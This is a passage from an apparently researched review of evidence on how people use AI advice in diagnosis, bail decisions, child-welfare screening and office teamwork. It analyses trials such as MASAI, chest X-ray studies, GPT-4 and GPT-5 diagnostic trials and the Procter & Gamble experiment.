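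Someone can also prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still use too little of it. If two estimates have independent errors and no consistent lean in one direction, the ideal weight on the AI is

ideal weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + AI's error variance)

The ideal weight on the AI's advice is 0.5 when the AI and the person are equally accurate. If the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, its error variance is a quarter of hers and the ideal weight is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A person who gives such an AI a weight of 0.45 is under-relying on it, even if she would have given a colleague's advice even less weight.

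*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) shows that people's response to the same advice also depends on what they believed beforehand. In the experiment, 377 people in the United States each saw 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the probability that the person was over 21, saw an AI's verdict on whether the person was more likely to be over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers paid them according to the accuracy of both estimates. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the AI's verdict.

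The size of the move followed a different pattern from the one standard probability theory predicts. Suppose an AI says "over 21" for 80% of people who are over 21 and for 20% of those who are under. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, an "over 21" verdict should multiply the odds that the person is over 21 by four.

| Belief before the AI says "over 21" | Belief after, by Bayes' rule | Change by Bayes' rule | What participants did on average |
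|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | +12 points | Moved most |
| 50% | 80% | +30 points | Moved less |
| 90% | 97% | +7 points | Hardly moved |

The 80% is an illustration, and there is no single correct answer when the AI's accuracy is unknown. But Kovach and colleagues told about half the participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each verdict, and in both groups people changed their beliefs most when the AI flatly contradicted a firm belief. They changed them less when they were unsure, which is when advice should change a belief most. Some of the large changes may be sensible second thoughts, since someone who claims to be 95% sure of a stranger's age from a photograph is probably overstating their certainty.

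Agreement had almost no effect on people who were already fairly sure. On average, people stopped responding to "over 21" if they already put the chance above 62%, and to "under 21" if they put it below 31%. Participants varied a good deal, and fewer than half showed such a cut-off. Ignoring agreement does little harm in this task, but it can do a great deal when two weak signals together justify action. In the earlier example of a rare disease, a doctor who learned nothing from the second flag would fail to treat a patient who is very probably ill.

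Kovach and colleagues also cite an experiment in which radiologists gave AI advice too little weight relative to what they already believed, which the researchers called automation neglect. That fits the low estimate of trust for the ChatBench workers. Both results are consistent with the physician trial, because people who give advice too little weight on average can still follow some wrong advice if they don't know which advice is wrong.

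### How much planted errors exaggerate

The recommendations contained errors in half the cases for one group in the physician trial, and in four of the seven cases that counted in the annotation experiment. Few organisations would keep a system with such a high error rate. If a flawed recommendation lowers performance on a case by 28 points and 5% of recommendations are flawed, the average loss compared with flawless advice is 1.4 points, a tenth of the loss in the trial.

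The share of suggestions that are wrong can change which reviewer appears better. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of wrong suggestions but also rejects 30% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of right ones.

| Share of suggestions that are wrong | Sceptic's accuracy | Enthusiast's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 57% (four of seven) | 72.9% | 68.6% |
| 5% | 70.3% | 79.0% |

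These catch rates are also invented, but they show why an office shouldn't choose sceptical reviewers based on Beck and colleagues' results. Sceptics did better with an AI that was wrong more than half the time. With a good AI, the harm from their extra rejections could outweigh the benefit of the extra errors they catch.

Planted errors may nevertheless understate the danger of each error. A physician who meets three bad recommendations in six cases may well become suspicious, while one who meets a bad recommendation every few weeks may have stopped checking. Complacency also occurs when people do several things at once, as hospital staff do, whereas participants in an experiment usually have one task. Even if the loss per flawed case doubled to 56 points, a 5% error rate would give an average loss of 2.8 points, well below the 14 points in the trial. A low average loss would still be serious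 if the rare errors were the ones that kill patients.

The choice of cases also matters. Researchers can plant an error in a case that a doctor would easily have got right, so the wrong advice can overturn a correct judgement. A real model may fail mostly on cases that doctors also find hard. Its errors would then change fewer answers from right to wrong, but doctors would be less able to notice them. The effect of planting errors therefore depends on how often doctors and the model get the same cases wrong, which a hospital would have to measure for its own staff and model.

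*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Evidence from ordinary practice is scarce and can be hard to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But if the chatbot was usually right, doctors who copied it would often have written much the same notes as doctors who worked alone. Copying would show mainly in the cases where the chatbot was wrong, and those cases would have little effect on a comparison of all the notes together.

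## Does AI assistance improve decisions in hospitals, courts and public agencies?

Doctors sometimes follow wrong suggestions from diagnostic software, but AI assistance can still improve diagnosis overall. It does so in breast screening and colonoscopy, at least in the sense that doctors find more abnormalities. It did not in one large experiment with chest X-rays, and trials with written diagnostic cases have had mixed results. The evidence from courts and public agencies is more limited, partly because these institutions often never learn whether a decision was right.

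### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested AI as an adviser to 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would treat or follow up. The AI gave its own probability for each finding, based on the X-ray alone.

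The researchers varied whether a radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether she saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. Some reassessed the same patients at least two weeks later under a different combination, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without AI. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so five chest specialists assessed every patient, and their average probability determined the correct answer.

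The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients with a finding above patients without it. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to them, but did not improve accuracy on average, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced their typical error by 4%. The experiment could have shown augmentation but found none, which also rules out synergy on average.

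Radiologists' average performance did not change with AI because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They did better with AI when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did worse with AI when they had been confident on their own that a finding was absent. About 48% of radiologists improved with AI.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with two mistakes. The first is underweighting the AI's evidence. In their statistical model, radiologists gave it a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence 0.88. The AI's weight is close to the trust of 0.285 that Kong and colleagues estimated for the ChatBench workers with a different model. Underweighting reduces the benefit of good advice, but by itself it can't make anyone worse than before. The harm came from the second mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating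 the AI's evidence as independent when both assessments were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding. But a radiologist who has already put the chance at 50% because of the same faint patch should probably take the AI's 30% as a sign that the patch is unconvincing and lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, where ideal reasoning would have lowered them.

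The researchers did not register this explanation in advance, though it fits the data better than the alternatives they tried. The AI is an academic system from 2019, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how current products perform. The finding about how people use AI may hold for longer. These radiologists had read how well the AI performed, seen it applied to 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test, and only 16% thought it inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI, unless people can learn to combine the evidence properly.

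Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an approved tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. The share of positive findings they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. The number of scans rose by 16% and the monthly number per radiologist nearly doubled, while reading speed and patient mortality did not change.

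These figures can't establish augmentation or synergy, because radiologists can agree with the tool when it is wrong. They may have rejected fewer findings because they learned that the tool was right, or because they stopped checking. The workload figures are also hard to credit to the AI. If the total workload rose by 16% while the workload per radiologist nearly doubled, roughly 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading these scans in a given month, which looks more like a change in staffing. Unchanged mortality is reassuring, but few patients die because of one misread scan, so a change in accuracy might not show up in mortality.

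### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for a human-AI team in medicine comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software gave each examination a risk score and sent it to one radiologist if the risk was low or intermediate, and to two if it was high. The software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single reader.

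The trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez summarises, and the group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

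| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, which follows almost directly from how the examinations were sorted. If 90 of 100 examinations go to one radiologist and 10 go to two, radiologists make 110 readings instead of the 200 needed when two read every examination, a 45% reduction.

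An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate of these cancers shows how often women whom radiologists had sent home were later diagnosed. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept AI support if the interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher than with two readers. The measured rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval: 35% lower to 18% higher). The trial therefore rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a decrease.

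Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, rose mainly because radiologists detected more cancers at screening. Based on the rates in the table, they found about 340 cancers with AI support and 260 without, while 82 and 93 women, respectively, later had interval cancers. Screening with AI support therefore found about 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer women had interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of the 80 are probably cancers that the next screening round would have caught. Others may grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

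MASAI shows augmentation against a demanding baseline of two radiologists, but it can't show synergy because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone.

The software decided how many radiologists read each examination, as well as advising them. This sorting explains the saved work. It can't by itself explain the extra cancers found, because no woman in the AI-supported group had more readers than the women in the other group. The radiologists must have been better at spotting cancer in the examinations they read. The decision support may have drawn their attention to places they would have missed. Knowing the risk group may also have helped, because it changes what a reader expects to find. Suppose the riskiest tenth of examinations contains 85% of the cancers. Then about 7 in 100 women in that high-risk group have cancer, compared with about 1 or 2 in 1,000 of the rest. A radiologist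 who knows an examination is high-risk can spend longer on it. The trial tested the sorting and decision support together, so it can't show how much each of these effects contributed.

Results from other programmes suggest that sorting is not essential for finding more cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI advice and 5.01 without it, and the number of women called back for further tests did not change significantly. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI-assisted reading, and false positives fell. A German study of more than 460,000 women reported detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. None of the three studies was a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the radiologists may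 explain part of the gain.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, comes closest to a test of synergy because it also scored the AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), and AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). The team did slightly better than two radiologists or the AI alone, though its advantage over two radiologists is of borderline statistical significance. Pooling ScreenTrustCAD with MASAI and the Korean study gives 13% more cancers (17% fewer to 55% more). *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using that figure because the three studies tested different arrangements. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* also stresses that the improvement depends on the tool and how a programme uses it.

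Colonoscopy is a simpler case. The software marks suspicious spots on the live video, and the doctor looks at each and decides. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it. A second trial, with 1,058 patients, found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first trial most of the gain was in small adenomas, and neither measured how many patients later developed cancer. Both show augmentation with AI that only advises. (Whether doctors then lose the skill of finding adenomas unaided is a separate concern.)

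### Physicians and language models

Diagnosing a patient from a written history differs from spotting a polyp because the doctor has to think of the disease before she can look for evidence of it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. All could use their normal reference works, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on much the same criteria as in the later trial with planted errors.

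Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not show that GPT-4 improved scores, but a modest improvement remains possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, much higher than the physicians with access to it, even though the transcripts show that they used it.

The 92% figure that made the trial famous is based on 18 answers, three for each case. The researchers had also refined their prompts over several attempts, while the physicians had to work out their own. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in prompting skill rather than from physicians ignoring the model. Written cases also suit a model because somebody has already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and typed them in.

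Some of the same researchers then tried to improve how physicians and the model worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a partner. It made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised both and invited discussion. One group of physicians saw the AI's assessment first, and the other committed to an answer before seeing it.

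*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, GPT-5, on hard kidney cases with 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France. Participants in the AI group answered, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the participant's top three diagnoses included the correct one.

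| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (physician first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

Physicians did better with AI than without it (augmentation) in the two later trials, but they did not outscore the AI alone in any of the three. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between their teams and the AI, whose mean score was 87% (median about 90%). Because the comparison included only 30 AI answers, it is weak evidence that the teams performed as well as the AI.

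GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials that used it, so the larger gain in the second probably comes more from the way of working than from a better model. But the second trial had no separate group without AI. Its 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI afterwards, according to *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper. The rise from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from physicians simply going over their answers again. A second look can't explain the 85%, because that figure comes from different physicians.

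The AI was also less independent as a second reader than its designers intended. They had told it to analyse the case before considering the physician's answers, but in a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, its own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it had not seen them. A hospital that uses such a system to catch errors would do better to withhold the physician's answer until the model has listed its own diagnoses.

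In the kidney trial, physicians did not use much of the correct advice they received. Participants corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. That looks far better than the result in the trial with planted errors, but the 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 was right and could do no damage. (The net gain of 84 correct answers raised accuracy by 32 points, which implies about 260 answers in all, and about a quarter of those were right at first.) The true rate among answers at risk is therefore probably higher than one in 69, though the trial gives no sign of widespread harm.

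Participants in the AI group got 25.4% right before they saw the suggestion, while the group without AI got 37.2%. The AI group may have tried less hard on a first answer because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the 20-point gain between groups is a safer measure than the 32-point rise within the AI group. The group without AI had no other reference works, unlike the physicians in the GPT-4 trials, and this may have enlarged the gain.

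Sánchez's review concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but it counts only the trial by Goh and colleagues. With the later ones included, the picture is mixed and on the whole positive:

- Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial in a lower-middle-income country in which physicians who had taken a course on AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.
- *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.
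- MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model approved in Europe for medical use. It made the diagnosis of rheumatic disease faster but no more accurate.

Models keep getting better at working alone. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks, including real emergency cases. The comparison did not test human-AI teams, and the model's advantage may be smaller in practice. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

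### Judges and the cases nobody can check

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will commit a crime or miss a court date if released. Many American courts give judges a risk score calculated from the defendant's age and record. Nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released, so researchers have outcomes only for the defendants whom judges chose to release, who are not typical. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

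Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. In court, the judge learns that 40 of them have jobs and family members who came to support them, and releases those 40. Four of them commit a new offence. Of the 60 who were detained, 30 would have offended if released. The reoffending rate in the records is therefore 10%, but it would have been 34% if all 100 had been released. An algorithm trained on these records will rate all 100 as low-risk, and a researcher who tests it against the same records will find it accurate.

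The problem exists in medicine too, since doctors order follow-up tests mostly for patients they suspect are ill. Agarwal and colleagues avoided it by having five experts assess every patient, and MASAI by waiting for interval cancers to appear. Courts have no equivalent, so some researchers instead rely on similar cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less at random. People whom only lenient judges release give an idea of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. Agarwal and colleagues note that this method can estimate rates for a whole population but can't determine the right answer in a single case.

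*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, the large majority did worse than the algorithm would have done. A small minority did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. The study compares judges using the algorithm with the algorithm alone, which is half of the test for synergy, and most judges failed that half. It doesn't show whether judges did better with the algorithm than they would have done without it.

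A randomised trial can answer that other question, even though the outcomes for detained people stay hidden. Imagine 1,000 cases in which the judge sees no score and 1,000 similar ones in which she does:

| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 560 | 590 |
| Released, new offence | 140 | 150 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 300 | 260 |

Cases were randomly assigned to come with a score or not, so about the same number of people in each group, N, would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge wrongly detained N − 560 people without the score and N − 590 with it, which is 30 fewer whatever N is. She also wrongly released 10 more people with the score, so she made 20 fewer errors in total if both kinds count equally. This calculation doesn't work for the algorithm alone, because it would have released some people whom the judge detained. Nobody knows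 how they would have behaved, so researchers can only give a range for the algorithm's errors.

Imai and colleagues analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023). Showing the judge the algorithm's score had little overall effect on bail decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. In a later analysis, members of the same group found that the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

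The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether judges or algorithms decide better. They cover different courts and algorithms, and Angelova and colleagues examine cases where the judge and the algorithm disagree. The answer also depends on how much weight is given to a wrongful release relative to a needless detention. Neither study shows that a court can expect better decisions just from giving judges a score.

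### When the score itself is wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool gives them a risk score based on public records about the family. For some time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), they report that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

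This is some of the best field evidence that people catch machine errors. The faults were real, not planted by researchers, and the screeners did not know that anyone would study their decisions. The screeners also had information from the call, which the tool lacked, and could look up the family's records.

But screeners could have produced this result without noticing that any score was wrong. Suppose they ignored the tool and judged each call on what they heard, and their judgement matched a correct score 75% of the time. If a faulty score bore no relation to the real risk, their judgement would match it only half the time. Their apparent overrides would double from 25% to 50%, even though no one had looked at the score. Screeners' decisions did change after the county introduced the tool, which suggests they didn't ignore it entirely. But the study can't distinguish screeners who spotted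 a bad score from screeners who gave every score little weight. Giving every score little weight limits the harm from faulty scores, but also the benefit from correct ones.

The study doesn't test augmentation or synergy either. A "correct" score is the one the tool should have displayed, not a record of what happened to the child, and the county learns much less about families it decides not to investigate. The study does show that the county's safeguard depended on people having information of their own. A clerk who saw only the AI's draft and the records it came from would have been much less likely to notice that the records were wrong.

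### What the settings that gained have in common

Doctors in colonoscopy and in the Korean screening programme improved with advice alone, so receiving only advice can't explain why other settings saw no gain. Radiologists gained nothing with chest X-rays and kidney specialists gained 20 points with written cases, so the results also don't fit a pattern in which AI helps with images but not text.

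A better candidate explanation is whether a person can check the AI's suggestion. A doctor who sees a marked spot on the bowel wall can look at it again, and a specialist given the name of a rare disease can check whether it fits the case. In both situations the AI supplies something she had overlooked, and she can judge it without knowing how reliable the AI is in general. A radiologist given a probability of "30%", or a judge given a risk score, has no new fact to check and must decide how much weight to give the number. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study went wrong at this task.

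How much room people have to improve also matters. Unaided participants in the kidney trial were right on 37% of answers, while physicians in the GPT-4 trials scored about 75% with reference works available. No trial has varied these conditions one at a time. The physicians in the first GPT-4 trial gained nothing, although they too could check the suggestions they received. However, Goh and colleagues left those physicians to decide whether to ask for suggestions, while Everett and colleagues showed a list of disagreements to every physician who had answered first.

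Within two years, a screening programme can also see from interval cancers what it missed, and change the threshold at which the software refers a case to a second reader. A bail court gets no comparable feedback when it detains too many people. It could get some by withholding the risk score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did.

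## What happens when office teams work with generative AI?

A product proposal or an advertisement can't be marked right or wrong as a diagnosis can, so researchers who study office work judge its quality by having people rate the output or by testing it on the public. Office staff often work in pairs or groups, and a manager may have to choose between giving an employee an AI and giving her a colleague, so researchers also need to compare people who use AI with human teams.

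### One person with AI, or two people without

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants each spent a day online between May and July 2024, developing proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. The AI ran on GPT-4, and those who had it received an hour's training. Experts who did not know how anyone had worked then rated each proposal's quality from 1 to 10, with more than three ratings per proposal on average.

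| Condition | Proposals | Quality, in standard deviations above working alone without AI | Average length in words | Share rated in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | 0 | 381 | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 115 | 0.24 | 412 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 886 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 925 | 15.0% |

A gain of 0.37 means a score about 10% higher. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, or better. The published standard errors imply that the true gap is between 0.09 in favour of the pairs and 0.35 in favour of the person with AI.

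The evidence that AI improves performance is clear only for people who worked alone. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). People who already had AI gained almost nothing, on average, from working with a colleague.

The experiment didn't include proposals written by the AI alone, so it can't test for synergy. This is a serious gap, because many participants submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost unchanged. Others kept none of its sentences and used it only to help them think. A high share of AI text doesn't prove that a participant was passive, since their expertise may have gone into the instructions. But GPT-4 might have scored just as well given only the company's brief.

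Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long, and evaluators may simply have liked the extra detail. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that, among people without AI, longer proposals did not get better ratings. That is limited reassurance if few of those proposals came anywhere near 900 words. Their better evidence comes from an earlier stage of the day. Every participant or pair first wrote down five ideas and then chose one to develop, and the ideas of those with AI were already better at that point. (Procter & Gamble funded the Harvard institute behind the study and four of its employees are co-authors, though the blind ratings leave less room for bias.)

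### Time, and the best proposals

The working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), also reports how long people took, which the main text of the journal version leaves out. Without AI, pairs and individuals took about the same time. Individuals with AI took 16.4% less time than individuals without it, and pairs with AI took 12.7% less.

These figures understate the labour saved, because a pair uses two people's time. If a person without AI needs 100 minutes, a pair without AI uses about 200 minutes of staff time and a person with AI uses 84. The person with AI uses 42% of the pair's labour to produce work of about the same quality, not counting an hour of training.

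Procter & Gamble cared most about exceptional proposals, since one successful product can pay for many failures. The paper emphasises that pairs with AI produced proposals in the top tenth 2.6 times as often as people working alone without it (about 19 of 126 proposals against 9 of 154). Their advantage over pairs without AI could be due to chance (p = 0.19), and their advantage over individuals with AI is borderline significant (p = 0.06).

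The comparison also counts a pair as one unit, although two people working separately could write two proposals. If each person with AI has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one of two separate proposals does so is 1 − 0.923², or 14.8%, almost the same as the 15.0% for a pair with AI. A company with two employees available would do about equally well whether they worked together or separately, provided it can recognise the better of two proposals.

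### Specialists who propose the same things

Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the experts rated technical and commercial proposals equally highly. Pairs without AI tended to produce proposals that leaned either technical or commercial, probably depending on which partner was more dominant, while pairs with AI more often produced proposals in between. This shift was modest. A statistic that measures whether scores form two clusters fell from 0.564 without AI to 0.482 with it. Evenly spread scores would give 0.556, so the clusters were faint even without AI.

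A balanced proposal doesn't show that its writer has learned the other speciality. A commercial manager using AI can submit a paragraph about absorbent materials that she could not defend to an engineer. The experts rated proposals written with AI as more novel and more commercially promising, but saw no significant difference in feasibility.

The paper also claims that AI can substitute for experience with the task. It compares participants who regularly develop new products with those who seldom do. Among people working alone, AI raised the regular developers' scores by 0.43 and the others' by 0.32, which is not a clear difference. Without AI, the two groups scored almost the same when working alone, so the less experienced had no deficit for AI to make up. However, pairs with at least one regular developer scored 0.31 higher than individuals, while pairs without one scored only 0.02 higher.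 AI was therefore about as useful to the less experienced as an experienced colleague would have been, but it did not bring weaker performers up to the level of stronger ones.

### Which workers and which tasks gain

*Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), AI assistance raised customer support workers' productivity by 15% on average, with larger gains for the less skilled. An experiment by Noy and Zhang on professional writing found the same pattern. AI cut the time for a task by 40% and raised quality by 18%.

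A plausible explanation is that the AI's suggestions overlap more with what experienced workers already know. A beginner learns something new from a suggested reply to an awkward customer, whereas an experienced colleague has probably given that reply many times. The Procter & Gamble staff had worked at the company for 10 to 12 years on average, so even those who seldom developed products knew its business well. That may be why the experiment shows no such pattern.

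The effect of generative AI depends on the task as well as the worker. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment in which some consultants at Boston Consulting Group were given GPT-4. They did better than consultants without it on tasks within the model's ability, but gave fewer correct answers on a task that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond the model. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, but the research dates from a time when generative AI had been publicly available for less than a year (Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, 2026). A current model might well solve the task that was beyond GPT-4.

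The experiment still shows that one tool can help and harm the same people's work on the same day. It doesn't show which effect will be larger in a given firm, because the researchers picked the difficult task deliberately and nobody knows how often such tasks come up. Suppose AI raises a consultant's score by 10 points on tasks it is capable of and lowers it by 20 points on tasks it isn't. The firm then benefits only if the AI is capable of more than two-thirds of the work.

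### Advertisements made with a stranger or an agent

Ju and Aral tested an agent that took part in the work without waiting to be asked, unlike the AI at Procter & Gamble, which responded when someone asked it something. In October 2024, they recruited 2,234 people in the United States to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each participant had 40 minutes and one partner, who was either another participant or an agent built on GPT-4o. Partners shared a screen on which both could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate images. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to act or wait, and the agent could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, but 94.5% of those paired with one guessed correctly.

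People with an AI partner made 50% more advertisements each than people with a human partner. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), which appears to analyse the same sessions, reports that people with an AI made 7,266 of the 11,024 advertisements. That is 5.8 each, compared with about 3.9 each for people with a human partner. But two people together made about 7.7, a third more than one person and an AI, so the AI replaced only part of a colleague's output.

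This experiment can't establish augmentation because nobody in it worked alone. The 50% difference could mean that the agent sped people up or that a human partner slowed them down. Two people had to agree before submitting an advertisement, while a person working with an AI could submit at any time, so some of the gap may be time that human pairs spent waiting for each other.

Another 1,168 people rated the advertisements on seven-point scales. Those made with AI scored 0.32 points higher for their text and 0.14 points lower for their images. Raters said they were equally likely to click on either kind. As with the consultants, the AI was better at some parts of the work than others, here within a single small job. Image models have changed a great deal since 2024, so images may no longer be the weaker part.

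### The test on real readers

In January and February 2025, Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report after clicking. For the click rate, the results are compatible with anything from about 6% fewer clicks for human-AI teams to about 4% more.

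Ju and Aral argue that AI produced a real gain despite this null result. Advertisements with better-rated text drew more clicks, about 3.5% more for each point on the scale. Since AI raised text ratings by about a third of a point, it should have raised clicks by about 1%. At the rates in this test, that is about 15 extra clicks for every million appearances. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, because Ju and Aral randomised who made the advertisements, not how good the text was. Well-written advertisements may have drawn more clicks for other reasons. In the abstract, they also attribute cheaper clicks to the better images made by human pairs, but that link was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for team type.

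The safest reading is that each worker with an AI produced more advertisements, and that these performed about as well as those made by workers without one.

### Instructions in place of conversation

People working with the agent sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner but made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. The agent contributed 58% of the text, whereas a human partner contributes half by definition. With the agent, the share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher and the share of social or emotional messages was 11 points lower. For example, people told the agent to produce a picture of someone at a desk, while people working with each other apologised for being slow and debated whether blue was better than green.

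An employee who turns to an AI instead of a colleague may therefore write more but talk less with other people. Some of the lost conversation matters little to the task, because an AI agent doesn't need encouragement or apologies. People with an AI partner who wrote mostly about the task made better advertisements, while human pairs who talked more socially made more of them. Neither pattern proves that the style of talk caused the result. Someone who knows what a good advertisement looks like will probably give clear instructions and would do well anyway.

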